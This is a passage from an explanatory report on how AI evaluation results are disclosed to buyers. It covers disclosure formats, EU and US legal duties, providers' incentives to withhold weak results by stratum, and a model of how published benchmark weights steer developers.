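There is little direct evidence about which formats help. One policy specialist interviewed by Reuel and colleagues called the time saved by their cards "huge", but the researchers have not yet run the systematic user tests they plan. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether their format is useful. They suggest testing whether readers can find a test's conditions, notice unsupported claims and work out how to challenge them.

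Crisan and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 30 people who used ordinary or interactive model cards. The participants' comments suggested that interactivity can help non-experts make sense of a model, but the study didn't measure whether they chose better models.

Evidence from medicine is stronger. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) randomly gave American adults one of two descriptions of a pair of heartburn drugs, one of which was much more effective than the other. Some people got the usual small print from the drugs' advertisements, and others got a "drug facts box", a table of each drug's benefits and side effects.

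| | Usual small print | Drug facts box |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that one drug was much more effective | 8% | 70% |
| Recognised that the side effects were similar | 38% | 80% |
| Would choose the better drug | 31% | 68% |

A plain table of this kind resembles a side-by-side table for X and Y, and in the trial it changed participants' choices as well as their knowledge. But the figures didn't depend on participants' circumstances, so they didn't have to reweight anything. The trial therefore supports publishing a clear comparison, but it doesn't show that readers can adjust one to their own mix of conditions.

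People find it very difficult to calculate figures like the detector's share of correct alarms. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined the results of 35 articles on such problems. About 4% of participants found the right answer when given percentages and about 24% when given counts, so most failed even with counts. "Of 210 alarms, 10 are right" is therefore a better way to describe the detector than its error rates alone.

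These results from other fields suggest that the most helpful formats are those in which the provider does the arithmetic, such as profiles, calculators and conditional statements. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving procurement staff the results for X and Y in different formats, along with a rough description of an office, and counting how many choose the better assistant with each format.

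### What providers must disclose by law

Mukundan and colleagues note that Articles 13 to 15 of the EU's AI Act cover information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and robustness in high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that state the system's level of accuracy, how it was measured, and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report performance for the specific people or groups on whom the deployer will use the system. This comes close to requiring results broken down by group, but the Article doesn't explicitly require a breakdown by task or language, or the number of test items behind each figure.

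The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. X's provider would normally have these duties if X decided or recommended who should receive a payment, but probably not if X only answered questions about opening hours.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Where the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An office can hardly ensure this without some idea of the mix of requests it receives.

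A council that builds an assistant on someone else's general-purpose model is in a weaker position. The model's provider must give the council enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The minimum set by Annex XII includes the model's intended tasks, input and output types, licence and some information about its training data, but no evaluation results. The council may therefore have to produce its own accuracy figures.

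The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as decisions about benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until then, an office that wants results by stratum should ask for them in its contract.

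The United States has no equivalent general duty, and NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks is voluntary. Health software is a partial exception. Under a 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, developers of certified health-records software must let users see information about the predictive tools they supply, including the intended use, known limits and measures of validity and fairness. The requirement took effect in January 2025, but that December the health department proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove it. A hospital should check whether the proposal has become final before relying on this information.

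### Why providers may leave out weak strata

X leads Y on the average but trails by 30 points on multi-step cases, so X's provider has a reason to publish only the average, and Y's provider has a reason to publish the breakdown. A provider may also have good reasons to leave out a row. The row may cover only five items, which is too few to support a figure, or a breakdown of safety results can show attackers which weaknesses to target.

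If a provider leaves out the accuracy for one stratum but publishes the rest, readers can work out the missing figure. Suppose X's report gives the average, the number of items in every stratum, and the accuracy for A, B and C. X answered 875 items correctly overall, including 570 in A, 180 in B and 105 in C, so it must have got 20 of the 50 items in D right, or 40%. The provider could hide this weak result by also omitting the accuracy for C. Readers would then know only that X got 125 of the 200 items in C and D right, which is consistent with any accuracy on D from 0% to 100%.

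Economists have reason to expect almost all providers to publish their results. If buyers assume that an undisclosed result is about average, every provider with a better result gains by publishing it. The providers that stay silent are then worse on average, so buyers lower their expectations, and the best of those providers now gain by publishing. In theory, this continues until only the worst provider stays silent.

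The argument requires buyers to be sceptical and to know that the provider has the result. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested it in a laboratory game, where one player could reveal or withhold a number and another had to guess it. Players with low numbers often withheld them, and the guesses about those numbers were too high on average, so withholding can be advantageous. An office can ask every supplier for the same four rows and treat a refusal as a bad sign, unless the supplier gives a convincing reason.

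### How published weights steer development

Published averages also influence what providers improve. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a benchmark designer and an AI developer. The designer publishes a weight for each item. The developer then decides how much effort to put into activities such as training on more text or on worked examples, weighing the expected score against the cost and the risk of a disappointing result.

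Let v be the list of published weights. The matrix M records how much improvement on each item the developer gets for its money, including cases where one activity improves several items. In the model, the developer's best response improves the items by M × v. If the strata of the benefits test are equally easy to improve and no activity helps more than one of them, each stratum improves in proportion to its weight. For every point gained on multi-step cases, accuracy on forms would then rise by four points if the weights match the test mix, or by one point if they match the office's mix.

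Haupt and colleagues then find the weights that would do society the most good, after subtracting the developer's costs and risk:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹ M w

Here w is the value to society of improving each item, Σ describes the random variation in results, and r is the developer's aversion to risk. For a single item the formula becomes

v* = x × w / (x + r × s)

where x is how easily the developer can improve the item and s is the variance of the result. If w and x are both 1, the best weight is 0.8 when r × s is 0.25, but only 0.5 when r × s is 1. An item should thus count for less than its value to society if results on it are noisy, because a cautious developer won't invest much in a gain that may not show up. For a rare stratum such as multi-step cases, this is an argument for more test items. They would reduce the part of the noise that comes from testing, though not the part that comes from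 unpredictable training.

The researchers estimated the three ingredients separately for questions from OLMES, a standard collection of benchmarks. To estimate value, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about where they wanted AI's help, and had a language model match the questions to kinds of work. On the automation measure, only 6% of the matching weight fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. Every mathematics question was worth less by the workers' standards than at least one general-knowledge question. To estimate ease of improvement, the researchers compared versions of a small model with different amounts of training. Training on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve performance on 50.3% of the questions, while pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, was the cheapest for only 14.3%. The median cost was 29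 times as high for questions in the pretraining group as for those in the worked-examples group. Weighting all questions equally would therefore tend to steer effort towards those where training on worked examples improves performance.

This evidence is about the questions and does not show how developers behave. The researchers did not calculate a final set of weights or observe a developer responding to one. The models came from different families and had 4 billion and 410 million parameters, far fewer than leading systems have. Workers' wishes also leave out the interests of other people, such as benefit claimants.

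A stratified report would change the incentives in the model, because no single set of weights would decide a system's success. If every office weighted the results by its own mix of cases and bought accordingly, the provider's incentives would reflect its customers' combined weights, and multi-step cases would count for as much as they do in the offices' work. This would not work if buyers still read only the average, or if providers chose which strata to publish. Haupt and colleagues leave the second problem open, because their model has one benchmark that the developer cannot avoid, whereas real developers choose which benchmarks to enter and which scores to disclose.
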